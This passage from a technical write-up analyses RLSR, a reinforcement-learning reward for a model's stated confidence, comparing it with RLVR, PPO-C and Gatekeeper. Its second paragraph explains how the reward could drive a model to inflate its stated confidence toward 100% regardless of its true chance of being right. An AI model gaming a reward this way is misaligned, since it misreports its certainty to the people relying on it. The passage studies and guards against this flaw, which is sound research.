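A right answer receives a reward of $\alpha_r$, and a wrong one receives a penalty of the same size. With four answers, the weights from lowest to highest confidence are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about eight times as large at the highest confidence as at the lowest. Ordinary RLVR gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. RLSR reportedly achieved a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than both RLVR and a version of RLVR with a Brier-score penalty, on familiar and new kinds of task.

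The reward has a weakness similar to that of PPO-C. An answer with a chance $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $(2q-1)\,\alpha_r$. If the other confidences in the batch stay the same, any answer that is more likely right than wrong has its highest expected reward at the top rank, whether its chance is 60% or 95%. Total reward for the batch would be highest if confidence followed the chance of being right, but the algorithm credits each response only with its own reward. Long training could therefore push many stated confidences to 100% and bring back the ties. The push is weaker for answers with a 60% chance of being right than for those with a 95% chance, which may preserve the order for a while.

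RLSR trains the model's stated confidence, not the token probabilities that Gatekeeper trains, so RLSR's results don't show how well a threshold on those probabilities would work. A developer who uses RLSR should measure the area under the curve and also count the distinct confidence values the model states on new questions, because the formula for the area assumes that no two answers have the same stated confidence.
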